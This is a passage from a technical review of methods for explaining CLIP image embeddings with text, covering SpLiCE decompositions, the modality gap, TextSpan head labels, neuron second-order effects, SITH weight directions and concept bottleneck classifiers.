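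Cosine reconstruction is therefore a poor measure of whether the words are faithful. Computing it after restoring the image mean also inflates it, since words unrelated to the photograph would then give a cosine of about 0.39 on the COCO figures. The low cosine between photograph and caption also means that centering does not satisfy the fourth condition.

### What the words leave out

Bhalla and colleagues say that SpLiCE combines high accuracy with low similarity because it captures the semantic information in CLIP but not the non-semantic components. But the part it misses may also include visible content that the dictionary has no good direction for.

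Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bhalla and colleagues' model treats lighting and camera orientation as non-semantic, although both are visible and matter to anyone asking what the embedding encodes. Their explanation also implies that the second condition fails, because if the encoder ignored such details, the embedding would contain no non-semantic information for the words to miss.

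Zero-shot accuracy cannot decide between the two views. *DEFTS* (2026), a paper on classification with few examples, points out that the predictions depend on an image embedding only through its projection onto the subspace spanned by the class texts. If *P* is that projection and *t* is the embedding of any class text, then

*x · t* = *Px · t*

The rest of the embedding is perpendicular to every class text and can change without affecting any score. STL10 has ten classes, so its texts span at most ten of the 512 dimensions. Agreement on STL10 can therefore be perfect even if everything in the other 502 is lost. ImageNet's 1,000 class texts can span the whole space, and SpLiCE loses much more accuracy on ImageNet, though the missing breed names also contribute.

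*DEFTS* also offers some support for the noise explanation. Classifiers that used only the projection onto the class-text subspace did better than those restricted to an equally large subspace containing the images' main directions of variation. On several datasets, including photographs of food, they also beat classifiers that used the full image embeddings, so the discarded part does behave like noise when the task is to identify a dish.

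The part of an image embedding that a sum of words leaves out can contain information that another task needs. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) projected image embeddings onto axes derived from class names. This helped with tasks resembling classification but made it harder to recognise the time of day, because the projection had removed some of that information. Time of day is visible in an image, so content outside a class-name subspace need not be noise. But words can also describe the time of day, so the experiment does not show that such content is impossible to name, and SpLiCE's dictionary is much broader than a list of classes.

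Retrieval gives more direct evidence about SpLiCE, because captions describe more of a picture than a class name does. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, Peirone and colleagues found that the original embeddings ranked a correct caption first for 67.2% of images and the SpLiCE embeddings for 36.4%. On COCO, the share fell from 51.9% to 32.3%. Some of this loss may come from wrong words in the SpLiCE list, and some from details that a short list leaves out. Either way, the SpLiCE embeddings lack information that helps match images to ordinary captions, and at least some of that information seems to be semantic.

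*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) notes that the dictionary also deliberately excludes non-English words and unsafe phrases, although CLIP encodes concepts related to nudity and violence. Any list of words would miss visual features with no verbal counterpart, such as the one for poor cropping that Dhimoïla and colleagues found.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that could address the dispute more directly. The test looks for preferred directions in the embeddings, which concepts create and pure noise lacks. Zhao and colleagues found the main axes along which a set of embeddings varies and measured how far the coordinates on those axes depart from the bell curve that noise would produce. They compared the result with the same measurement on copies of the data in which they had rotated each embedding independently at random. Photographs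 from ImageNet showed clear structure. Images of random pixels did not, with *p*-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on two versions of the test, where a value below 0.05 would indicate structure.

Zhao and colleagues applied the test to whole embeddings. The same test on SpLiCE's residuals could show whether the missing part has structure, although structure alone would not prove that it is visible content. The available evidence suggests that some of what the words leave out is irrelevant to naming objects, and some is content that a viewer could see and often describe.

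### Removing a concept

If an explanation names the right concepts, a user should be able to remove one without changing the others. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They set the weights on words for glasses to zero, rebuilt the embeddings and used a zero-shot classifier to predict whether each person wore glasses. They also trained linear classifiers (probes) on the word weights and removed the probes' reliance on the same words. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time for glasses.

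| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original embeddings | 98% | 91% |
| Zero-shot, rebuilt from words | 97% | 88% |
| Zero-shot, glasses words removed | 96% | 69% |
| Probe on word weights | 89% | 88% |
| Probe, glasses words removed | 85% | 59% |

The removal was selective, lowering accuracy on glasses by 19 to 29 points and accuracy on gender by at most 4. It was also incomplete, since 69% accuracy on glasses is well above chance. Other words on the list presumably still carried some information about glasses.

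The zero-shot test is partly circular. The classifier scores an image by its similarity to a text about glasses, and the intervention removes a multiple of nearly the same text direction, so the score has to fall. The probe is better evidence because its training determined which words it relied on, and it relied on the words for glasses. Both tests use the rebuilt embeddings, which lack the residual, so they do not show that subtracting the same words from an original CLIP embedding would hide the glasses from a classifier trained on images.

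In another test, Bhalla and colleagues used the bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. When they removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking" and similar words from a probe, its accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 60%, while its accuracy on landbirds over land fell by one percentage point. The words had correctly described part of the background the probe was using.

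Some decompositions include words that don't describe the pictures. For ImageNet's "kimono" class, "doll" was among the seven most common words, although every photograph showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. If they are right, the explanation is faithful to the embedding even though it misdescribes the photograph. The word could also come from the decomposition itself, for example if "doll" happened to be the closest match for a part of the embedding that the other words left unexplained. Changing the pictures and checking whether the weight on "doll" also changed would help to separate these possibilities.

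### Learning the dictionary from images

Several later methods reconstruct image embeddings without using text embeddings. Zhao and colleagues find a set of perpendicular directions in the image embeddings and rotate them so that each image has large coordinates on only a few. They then label each direction with the descriptions whose text embeddings have the largest inner products with it. With a similar number of concepts, their reconstructions had a much higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than SpLiCE's did. Much of this advantage is expected, because the first step finds the directions that best reconstruct the image embeddings, whereas SpLiCE has to use the directions of words. The modality gap no longer limits the reconstruction, but it can still affect the labels.

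Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any fixed dictionary. If the true concept directions differ from every combination of the dictionary's entries by at least δ, then the reconstruction error is at least δ multiplied by a measure of how strongly the least prominent concept appears in the data. The bound is above zero only if the dictionary cannot express the true concepts even with negative weights and any number of entries. SpLiCE's 15,000 embeddings almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, which makes δ zero. Its errors come from requiring few, non-negative weights, which the theorem does not cover.

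Zhao and colleagues represented the embeddings of bird photographs with 50 learned directions, then removed the directions related to backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Keeping all 50 directions gave 39.0%, so the gain came from the removal. On photographs from wildlife cameras, keeping all 50 directions lowered accuracy from 6.2% to 3.8%, but removing the background directions raised it to 18.8%.

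Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct embeddings almost perfectly. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between original and reconstructed embeddings, with about 80% of the learned vectors inactive. If the dictionary has several thousand vectors, hundreds are active for each input, far more than the 10 to 30 words in a SpLiCE explanation. Over 120 interpretable concepts were verified with the paper's method, so accurate reconstruction did not by itself name every vector.

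*SCoCCA* (2026) uses image–text pairs to choose its dictionary. It centres both modalities and applies canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in the image embeddings and directions in the text embeddings whose coordinates rise and fall together across pairs. The resulting dictionary lies on the image side, and a lasso selects a few of its entries for each image. The method therefore learns the correspondence between words and images from data instead of assuming that a word and its visual counterpart share a direction. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) decomposes images using image embeddings alone, and uses text only to supply provisional labels and interpret the result.

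### Keeping the words but changing the goal

Peirone and colleagues keep a dictionary of words but argue that the modality gap makes close reconstruction the wrong goal. Their method, GRACE, computes the cosine between the image and each word. A small network multiplies each cosine by a factor between 0 and 1 to shrink the less relevant ones, and a further step turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. GRACE then rotates the weighted sum of word embeddings with a learned matrix. The rotation can move the sum from the text region to the image region without changing the angles between words. Training aims to preserve the similarities between images and to make each rebuilt embedding closest to its own original.

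GRACE uses the scaling network because the raw cosines tend to be positive for too many words, which Peirone and colleagues attribute to synonyms in the dictionary. The constant and the concept term in every cosine between an image and a text would have a similar effect, and GRACE does not subtract the means before computing its cosines. The network can learn to compensate for these terms, but the training objective does not require it to.

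On ImageNet, embeddings rebuilt by GRACE had an accuracy of 48.0% and matched CLIP's predictions 60% of the time, against 42.9% and 51% for SpLiCE. GRACE had an advantage because it was trained on ImageNet and its dictionary came from ImageNet captions. The comparison also included EXPLAIN-R, from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model*, which trains a substitute for CLIP's embeddings from concepts evident in the image. According to Peirone and colleagues, it gets those concepts from a separate captioning model. EXPLAIN-R was the most accurate of the three, at 50.8%, but matched CLIP's predictions only 50% of the time, so concepts from a captioner can improve a classifier without describing what CLIP encodes.

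Peirone and colleagues also compared the word weights with human judgments of how similar two videos are in their actions, subjects, objects, locations and order of events. The average rank correlation was 0.56 for GRACE's weights and 0.51 for SpLiCE's, compared with 0.52 for the video model's original embeddings. Despite SpLiCE's poor reconstruction, its weights matched the human judgments about as well as the original embeddings did.

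In examples from the same videos, removing one word from a SpLiCE decomposition sharply lowered the similarity between two related videos, while GRACE's score barely changed. Peirone and colleagues count this against SpLiCE, because a single wrong or missing word can distort the comparison. But for a user who wants to know which concepts a score depends on, a large change when an important word is removed may be what a faithful explanation should show. The test would be more informative if it separated words that are true of both videos from words that SpLiCE included by mistake.

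Other researchers have applied SpLiCE to new kinds of embedding. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) uses it on encoders that turn geographic locations into vectors, and replaces the image mean with the mean location embedding. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) decomposes text embeddings before and after training adjusts the wording of a prompt. Both its dictionary and its target embeddings come from the text encoder, so the modality gap cannot explain a poor decomposition. The study does not include an intervention test, so it does not show whether the words it finds account for the prompt's effect on classification.

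## Naming attention heads, neurons and weight directions with text

Component labelling describes the parts of the encoder that produce an image embedding, rather than the finished embedding that a sparse decomposition describes. The labels are based on how a part's contribution varies across many images, or on single directions taken from the network, so the modality gap biases them differently than it biases a ranking of words for one photograph.

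### Splitting the output into contributions

A vision transformer, a common kind of CLIP image encoder, cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It adds one more token, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and becomes the image embedding. Every layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's current vector. The final class token is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything the layers added to it.

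A matrix *P* then maps the class token into the space that images share with text. Because *P* is linear, it can act on each term of the sum separately:

*x* = *P*(starting value) + Σ *P*(attention steps) + Σ *P*(MLPs)

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the attention terms further. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds a weighted sum over the tokens. The contribution that one head makes from token *i* is

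*aᵢ P W zᵢ*

Here *zᵢ* is the token, *W* is a matrix that determines what the head copies, and *aᵢ* is the attention weight, which determines how much the head copies from that token. Summing these terms over all tokens gives the head's contribution to the embedding, and summing them over all heads and layers instead gives one patch's contribution.

The split is exact for the embedding before CLIP rescales it to length one. Many versions of CLIP also normalise the class token just before *P*. Gandelsman and colleagues handle this by absorbing the scaling into *P* and dividing the leftover term equally among all the contributions. The split covers only direct contributions. When a head affects the embedding by changing what later layers receive, that effect appears under the later layers.

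To find out which parts of the model matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced their contributions with averages over ImageNet, a procedure called mean-ablation. Doing this to all the MLPs at once lowered the zero-shot accuracy of a large OpenCLIP model only from 75.25% to 74.12%. The early attention layers also mattered little. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total.

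### How TextSpan labels a head

TextSpan, the labelling algorithm from the same paper, takes one head's contributions to the embeddings of many images and a pool of candidate texts. ChatGPT wrote the main pool of 3,498 short image descriptions, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" and "An isosceles triangle".

1. Project every text embedding onto the space that the head's contributions span. A head writes to only a small part of the shared space, and the rest of a text embedding is perpendicular to everything it writes.
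2. Compute the inner product of every text with the head's contribution to every image.
3. For each text, compute the variance of these inner products across the images, and choose the text with the largest variance.
4. Subtract from every contribution its component along the chosen text.
5. Subtract the same component from every remaining text.
6. Return to step 2 until the list has the desired number of texts.

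The variance matters because a head that adds the same amount of "dog" to every image doesn't help distinguish dogs from cats. The method resembles principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, except that every direction has to come from a text. Steps 4 and 5 keep near-synonyms off the list, because once the algorithm has chosen "Image with a red color", a text about crimson explains little of the remaining variance.

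### What the gap does to the variance

Write one head's contribution to an image as *c* = *c̄* + *c′*, where *c̄* is the head's average contribution, and write a text as *y* = *ȳ* + *y′*. Their inner product expands into four terms, as it does for whole embeddings. For a given text, the constant *c̄ · ȳ* and the concept term *c̄ · y′* are the same in every image, so they drop out of the variance. This leaves

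Var(*c · y*) = Var(*c′ · ȳ*) + 2 Cov(*c′ · ȳ*, *c′ · y′*) + Var(*c′ · y′*)

The last term is the variance that TextSpan is meant to find, which is the head's variation along whatever distinguishes this text from the others. The first term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which text is chosen. The middle term is a cross term that differs from text to text and can be positive or negative. It favours a text if the images that match it best are also those for which the head writes most strongly towards the average text.

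The concept term, which distorts a ranking of words for one photograph, is therefore harmless here, and the image term, *c′ · ȳ*, causes the bias. Centering the head's contributions leaves every variance unchanged. Centering the texts removes both terms, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. Users can check whether an implementation avoids the bias by looking for a line that subtracts the mean text embedding.

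The following example uses invented numbers. A head's contributions vary along a colour axis (variance 4), a brightness axis (variance 3) and the axis of the text mean (variance 1). Brighter photographs tend to lie closer to the average text, so the brightness and text-mean axes have a covariance of 1.5. Colour is unrelated to both. The text mean has length 0.7, and each text adds 0.5 along its own axis, except "dark scene", which subtracts 0.5.

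| Text | Shared term | Cross term | Signal variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red object" | 0.49 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| "bright scene" | 0.49 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 2.29 |
| "dark scene" | 0.49 | −1.05 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

The head varies most with colour, but TextSpan would choose "bright scene" first and "dark scene" last, even though both measure the same axis. With centred texts, "red object" would come first and the other two would tie.

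The projection in step 1 also keeps more of some text embeddings than others. TextSpan compares inner products instead of cosines, so a text whose projection is twice as long gets four times the variance. Gandelsman and colleagues state that they aim to explain as much of the head's variance as possible, which for a single text would require dividing the text's variance by the squared length of its projection. It makes sense to favor long projections somewhat, since a text that barely overlaps with the head's output space is mostly about something else. But a projection can also be long because the mean of the text embeddings lies partly in that space, and centering the texts would correct only this part of the advantage.

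The bias should fade as the list grows, because each chosen text contains the text mean, and removing that text also removes part of what all the texts share. The average cosine between two COCO captions in CLIP, 0.51, gives a rough idea of how fast the bias fades. If every pair of texts had this cosine, the first removal would eliminate 51% of the squared length of the shared component, the first two together 68%, and the first five 84%. Many of TextSpan's candidates begin with the same words, such as "Photo taken in", so their cosines are probably higher and the bias probably fades faster. The proportions inside one head's output space may also differ from those in the full space.

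The first label therefore deserves the most caution. The cross term is largest when TextSpan chooses that label, and removing the label's direction also removes variation along the text mean that is unrelated to that text. Gandelsman and colleagues did not measure the cross term, so its size is unknown. Rerunning the algorithm with centred texts and comparing the first few labels of each head would show whether the cross term affects them, and would take little compute.

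### How well the head labels hold up

Many of the 64 heads received lists with an obvious theme. In the large model, the first texts for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Another head's list consisted of places, from the Arizona desert to Cyprus, and a third's covered numbers of people and objects. Other heads received mixed lists, such as one that began with "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge" and "A photo with the letter R". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right descriptions, or that some heads make sense only in combination.

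The contents of the text pool made some themes more likely to appear. After a first round of descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had already found, such as colours and letters. The pool therefore had many texts that could describe a head that responds to colour, but fewer for a head with a less familiar role.

To test the labels, they replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto its list of texts, and replaced everything else in the encoder with its average. With 60 texts per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model. Averaging the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by about 1.1 points, so the texts can explain only part of the drop.

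This result is weaker evidence than it appears. *From Weights to Concepts*, which analyses the same model, reports that each head's matrix has rank 64. A head's contributions therefore occupy only about 64 of the 768 dimensions, and 60 independent directions within that space preserve nearly all of its output, whatever their names mean. Shorter lists are a harder test, and Gandelsman and colleagues compared the descriptions with the 3,498 most common English words and with 3,498 random vectors, using lists of 10 to 60 entries. The descriptions gave higher accuracy at every length, so they fit the heads' output better than arbitrary directions do.

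A second test used the waterbird and landbird photographs, whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier. Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists, marked every head whose texts were about locations, and replaced those heads' contributions with their averages. The table gives the accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. For comparison, they removed ten heads at random and kept the best result of five attempts.

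| OpenCLIP model | Unchanged | Random heads removed | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Large | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| Huge | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads helped in all three models, and helped more than removing the best random choice of heads. The gain was much larger in the large model than in the other two, though a lucky random choice could also have produced ten of its 25 points. Still, Gandelsman and colleagues used the labels to predict an effect and then produced it. The test depends only on the theme of each list, so a few wrong texts would not have changed the result.

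*From Weights to Concepts* repeated the experiment on the large model and found an improvement from 47.9% to 68.0%. It set the heads' contributions to zero instead of to their averages, which may explain part of the difference. A head's average contribution is part of the image mean, and deleting it changes each class's score by a fixed amount, which can differ between "waterbird" and "landbird".

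Gandelsman and colleagues also examined single heads without using text. For a given image, they searched for the images whose contributions from the head had the largest inner product with that image's contribution. For a head labelled with colours, these nearest neighbours had similar colours, and for a counting head they showed the same number of objects. The comparisons are between images only, so the modality gap cannot have produced these results, but the researchers present them as examples without an accuracy figure.

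### Heatmaps with centred text

The same split can show where in the picture a concept comes from. Gandelsman and colleagues compute the inner product of each patch's contribution with the embedding of a text such as "An image of a dog". Patches with high scores should show the dog.

In a footnote, they mention a correction. From each heatmap they subtract the average heatmap over all the ImageNet class descriptions, in order to "normalize out bias terms". If *cᵢ* is the contribution of patch *i*, *t* the class text and *t̄* the mean of all the class texts, the corrected score is

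*cᵢ · t* − *cᵢ · t̄* = *cᵢ ·* (*t* − *t̄*)

This is the same as centering the text, with the class descriptions as the reference set. Without it, a patch that writes strongly towards the average class text would score highly for every class. The heatmap method includes this correction, but the published version of TextSpan does not.

The corrected heatmaps separated objects from their backgrounds better than earlier methods. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, they classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report the result without the correction, so it is unknown how much centering contributed to this lead.

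They also subtract one description's heatmap from another's to see which regions match one description better than the other. Both descriptions share the text mean, so it cancels in the subtraction and needs no further correction.

### Neurons as signed sums of text

Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number per token and write a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Their direct contributions to the embedding are nearly constant across images, which makes them useless for labelling. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore follow a neuron's output one step further, through the attention heads of later layers and from there straight to the embedding. If the neuron has activation *pᵢ* on token *i* and writes the vector *w*, its second-order effect is

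Σ *pᵢ aᵢ P W w*

where the sum runs over all tokens and all heads in later layers, each with its own *aᵢ* and *W*.

When a neuron is switched off, other parts of the network compensate, so recording every change in the output can understate the neuron's effect. In one layer of a small CLIP model, removing the second-order effects of all neurons lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while removing their total effects lowered it only to 52.3%.

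Each neuron had a strong second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and the effect pointed mostly along one line. Gandelsman and colleagues computed the first principal component *r* of a neuron's effects on the images where they were strongest, then replaced the neuron's effect on every image with a constant plus a multiple of *r*. This hardly changed accuracy, so a neuron can be labelled by finding texts for the single vector *r*.

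For this they used orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the text whose inner product with the unexplained remainder is largest in absolute value, then refits all the weights, which may be negative. The candidate texts were either common English words or about 28,000 descriptions of ImageNet classes. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. But 128 directions chosen from thousands can approximate almost any vector in 512 dimensions, so a comparison with random vectors, like the one for TextSpan, would show how much of that accuracy depends on the meaning of the texts.

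Many words in the lists fit the images that activate the neuron. One neuron got "snowy" and "frost", and another got "yacht" and "cabriolet" because it responds to both boats and cars. But 15 of the 64 texts the paper lists for eight neurons have negative weights, and some are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron has positive weights on "bus" and "wheelchairs" and negative weights on "filings" and "percussion".

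The modality gap is a possible explanation, but this is an inference from the algebra that Gandelsman and colleagues did not test. A principal component is a direction of variation, so it resembles a displacement, while a weighted sum of text embeddings contains their mean multiplied by the total weight.

If *r* has no component along *ȳ*, a good approximation needs weights that add up to about zero, so some of them must be negative. Suppose *r* is a pure snow direction and every word is an equal mix of the text mean and its own meaning, so that unrelated words have a cosine of 0.5. The algorithm first chooses "snow" with a weight of 0.71, which explains half of *r* but adds an unwanted 0.5 along the text mean. Every unrelated word now has an inner product of −0.35 with the remainder, so the algorithm next chooses an arbitrary word and gives it a negative weight. With centred texts, "snow"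 would have matched *r* exactly, and the algorithm would have stopped after one word.

Negative words can also appear because a neuron's output really does point away from a concept, or because matching pursuit gives similar texts large weights of opposite sign when the differences between them fit some detail of *r*. One neuron has positive weights on "runners" and "races" when the candidates are words, but a negative weight on "Photograph taken during a race" when they are descriptions. Cancelling the text mean wouldn't single out a text about racing, so a different cause is more likely there. Perhaps the sign of *r*, which is arbitrary, differed between the two runs. If the gap is the cause of negative words, the weights should add up to about zero, and the unrelated negative words should disappear once the texts are centred.

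Gandelsman and colleagues tested the labels by using them to fool CLIP. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they collected words from the labels of the neurons that matter most for telling the two apart, asked a language model to write scenes containing a dog and those words, and had an image generator draw them. Of 100 pictures of dogs, CLIP mistook an average of 22.7 for deer. The average was 0.3 with words from random neurons, and 3.3 with words whose text embeddings pointed most strongly from one class to the other. With ships and trucks, CLIP mistook 5.7 ships for trucks when the neuron words were used and none when the alternatives were. Most of the pictures did not fool CLIP, but the neuron words carry information about its errors that comparing text embeddings misses.

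They also made heatmaps by averaging the activations of the 200 neurons whose directions have the largest absolute inner products with the embedding of a class name. In a small CLIP model, these heatmaps classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for the earlier patch heatmaps. The class name embeddings were apparently not centred. If so, a neuron that writes strongly along the text mean could be selected for every class, and centring the embeddings might improve the heatmaps further.

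The approach also applies to CLIP models with older ResNet-based image encoders, in which a convolutional network feeds a single attention layer. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) separated each neuron's effect by attention head and found that a single direction approximates the effect of each neuron-head pair. Only a small share of the pairs contributed significantly to the output.

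### Directions in the weights

TextSpan's labels depend on the images used to compute the variances. A head that responds to flags gets no label about flags if the images contain none. *From Weights to Concepts* avoids this with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which analyzes a head's matrix *W* directly.

Singular value decomposition writes *W* as a sum of simple parts. Each part has a reading direction *u*, a writing direction *v* and a strength σ. The more a token points along *u*, the more of *v* the head adds. The large OpenCLIP model has 64 such parts per head and 4,096 in its last four layers. SITH maps each writing direction into the shared space and describes it as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database with more than 1.3 million entries.

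The method chooses concepts one at a time, scoring each candidate by its inner product with the part of the direction not yet explained, plus a bonus for resembling the concepts already chosen. For the strongest part of one head, it chose "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". The bonus makes lists easier to read, but a list's coherence is then partly due to the bonus and does not by itself show that the direction has one meaning.

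The paper measures fidelity as the cosine between the original direction and its reconstruction from the concepts. Without the bonus, fidelity was high but the lists were less coherent. Taking the concepts most similar to the direction gave coherent lists but poor fidelity, and adding more concepts barely improved the fidelity. SITH came between the two. No method reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 concepts, and fidelity was lower in earlier layers.

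The paper suggests that the missing part is noise or other non-semantic information. The measurement also accounts for some of it, because this model's writing directions have 1,024 dimensions and the shared space has only 768, so whatever *P* discards cannot be recovered. This alone would limit the cosine to about 0.87 for a random direction, although directions that matter for the output probably lose less. In the paper's experiments, replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions barely changed zero-shot accuracy on several datasets.

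### The sign of a singular vector

SITH handles the modality gap as SpLiCE does, by subtracting the mean image embedding from the direction and the mean text embedding from the concepts. However, the direction is a singular vector, not an image embedding, and its sign is arbitrary because reversing both *u* and *v* leaves *W* unchanged. The head adds a positive or negative multiple of *v* depending on the token, so both *v* and −*v* matter, and a consistent method should give them opposite scores for every concept.

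SITH does not quite do so, judging from its formulas. (This, too, is an inference that the paper does not test.) Before mapping a direction into the shared space, SITH applies the encoder's final normalisation, which adds a learned constant. Let *s* be the part of the result that changes sign with *v*, and *b* the part that comes from the constant. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, a concept *t* then has the scores

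*s · t* + (*b* − *x̄*) *· t* for *v*

−*s · t* + (*b* − *x̄*) *· t* for −*v*

The second term is the same at both ends of the direction. If the learned constant made up the whole image mean, this term would be zero and subtracting the mean would be the right correction. To the extent that the image mean comes from other sources, SITH subtracts something the direction never contained, which favors concepts unlike the average photograph at both ends.

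With CLIP's figures for COCO, the effect could be large. If *b* were zero and *v* perpendicular to the image mean, the two centred directions would have a cosine of −0.36 instead of −1. Running SITH on −*v* and checking for concepts that appear on both lists would show whether this happens in practice. Centring the concepts while subtracting only *b* from the direction would make the two sets of scores exact opposites.

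The existing evidence covers only one end of each writing direction, labelled *v*. The paper retrieved the images most similar to *v* from a collection of 12 million and had a vision-language model judge whether they fitted the concepts for that end. Agreement was high, particularly in the last layer, and higher than for TextSpan's labels. Labels for −*v* could be tested in the same way, using images from the opposite end.

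Other results suggest that the themes are more reliable than the signs. In the head with the red direction, the matching reading direction got the label "yellowish", and the next pair runs from orange to purple. Taken literally, the first pair would mean that the head turns yellow into red. The paper treats such pairs as evidence that the head deals with colours, which is plausible. It also notes that labels for reading directions have lower fidelity because those directions belong to an earlier stage of the network.

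The sign can matter when someone edits the model. To remove background information from the bird classifier, the paper set σ to zero for every direction whose concepts a language model rated as related to places. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, slightly higher than when whole heads were removed. The sign doesn't matter for this edit, because setting σ to zero removes both *v* and −*v*. For some directions with moderately unsafe concepts, the paper instead set σ to −1 to push embeddings away from those concepts. But if a head sometimes writes *v* and sometimes −*v*, this edit would push some embeddings towards them. Together, the edits for unsafe concepts had little effect. With unsafe images as queries, the share of searches that found the matching safe caption among the top ten rose from 38.9% to 40.4%.

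The agreement between SITH and TextSpan is the best evidence that the gap does not determine the themes. TextSpan uses activations and leaves the texts uncentred, while SITH uses weights and centres both sides. For the same head of the large model, TextSpan's list includes "Urban park greenery" and "Urban subway station", and SITH's includes "outdoor concert" and "conference center". For a neighbouring head, both list clothes, body parts and furniture. SITH also found heads for colours, places and materials in other CLIP-like models, including one with a different architecture. If the text mean had produced the themes, centring should have changed them. There is no similar evidence for the order of the texts within a theme.

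### Vision models other than CLIP

Many vision transformers have no text encoder, so their components can't be compared with text directly. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* automatically splits such a model's output into contributions from its components and uses a linear map to bring each contribution into CLIP's space. A scoring function ranks the components by their importance for a given feature, such as colour. The paper applies the method to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT, and uses the results to search for images by text and to reduce reliance on misleading backgrounds.

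The linear map does not avoid the modality gap. If it reproduces CLIP's image embeddings well, its outputs lie among those embeddings, away from the text embeddings, and the choice between centred and uncentred texts has the same consequences as in CLIP. The map also adds error because it can carry over only what the other model and CLIP both represent in linearly related ways. A component of DINO that responds to something CLIP ignores would map to a short or arbitrary vector, but it would still be labelled with the nearest text. Checking how much of a component's variation survives the mapping would help identify such labels.

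## Concept scores in bottleneck classifiers

The modality gap distorts the concept scores in a bottleneck model. Training the final layer, which turns these scores into a class, compensates for much of the distortion, so the classifier can be accurate even when its concept scores are misleading.

### Three ways of scoring concepts with CLIP

Early concept bottleneck models needed people to mark which concepts appeared in each training image. CLIP makes this unnecessary because it can score an image for a concept using only the concept's name.

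The most direct method uses the text embedding of the concept's name as an axis. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, score concept *j* as *x · cⱼ* / ‖*cⱼ*‖², which is the cosine when both embeddings have length one. A sparse linear layer with an intercept for each class then makes the prediction. They also describe a version without text, which trains a linear classifier to separate images with a concept from images without it. The classifier's weight vector becomes the axis. Unlike a text embedding, that vector is a displacement and contains no modality mean. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the text version reached 60.0% accuracy and the image version 52.0%. But the text version had 527 concepts and the image version only 170, so the comparison doesn't show that text gives better axes.

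A second method uses CLIP only to produce training labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to list concepts that describe each class, then computed the CLIP cosine between every training image and every concept. They trained a linear map from the features of another vision network so that its output for each concept rises and falls with these cosines. For each concept, the training loss standardises both sets of values by subtracting their mean over the images and dividing by their standard deviation, then cubes them to give more weight to the images that score highest. The final layer receives standardised scores and has an intercept, and each class uses 25 to 35 concepts. With 4,505 concepts, the model classified 72% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76% for the original network.

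*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents LaBo, which feeds the raw inner products into a linear layer. A softmax makes the layer's weights positive and normalises them, and the prediction formula has no intercept. With one labelled image per class, LaBo's accuracy averaged 63.4% over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on the image embeddings. With all the training data, the linear classifier averaged 87.4% and LaBo 85.7%.

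### What the final layer absorbs

Suppose the final layer gives concept *j* the weight *wₖⱼ* for class *k* and adds an intercept *bₖ*. Splitting the image and concept embeddings into means and remainders, as before, turns the score of class *k* into three parts:

[*bₖ* + Σⱼ *wₖⱼ* (*x̄ · cⱼ*)] + (Σⱼ *wₖⱼ*) (*x′ · ȳ*) + Σⱼ *wₖⱼ* (*x′ · c′ⱼ*)

The bracket, which contains the constant and all the concept terms, is the same for every image, so training can set *bₖ* to give it any value. If the training penalty applies only to the weights, adding a different constant to each concept's scores changes neither the best weights nor any prediction. Scoring a concept too high by the same amount in every photograph therefore doesn't affect accuracy. Sato and colleagues found a bias towards certain classes in zero-shot classifiers, which have no trained intercept to offset it.

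Standardising each concept over the training images has the same effect. It subtracts *x̄ · cⱼ*, which amounts to centring the images with the training set as the reference. It doesn't centre the texts, so the image term, *x′ · ȳ*, remains in every score.

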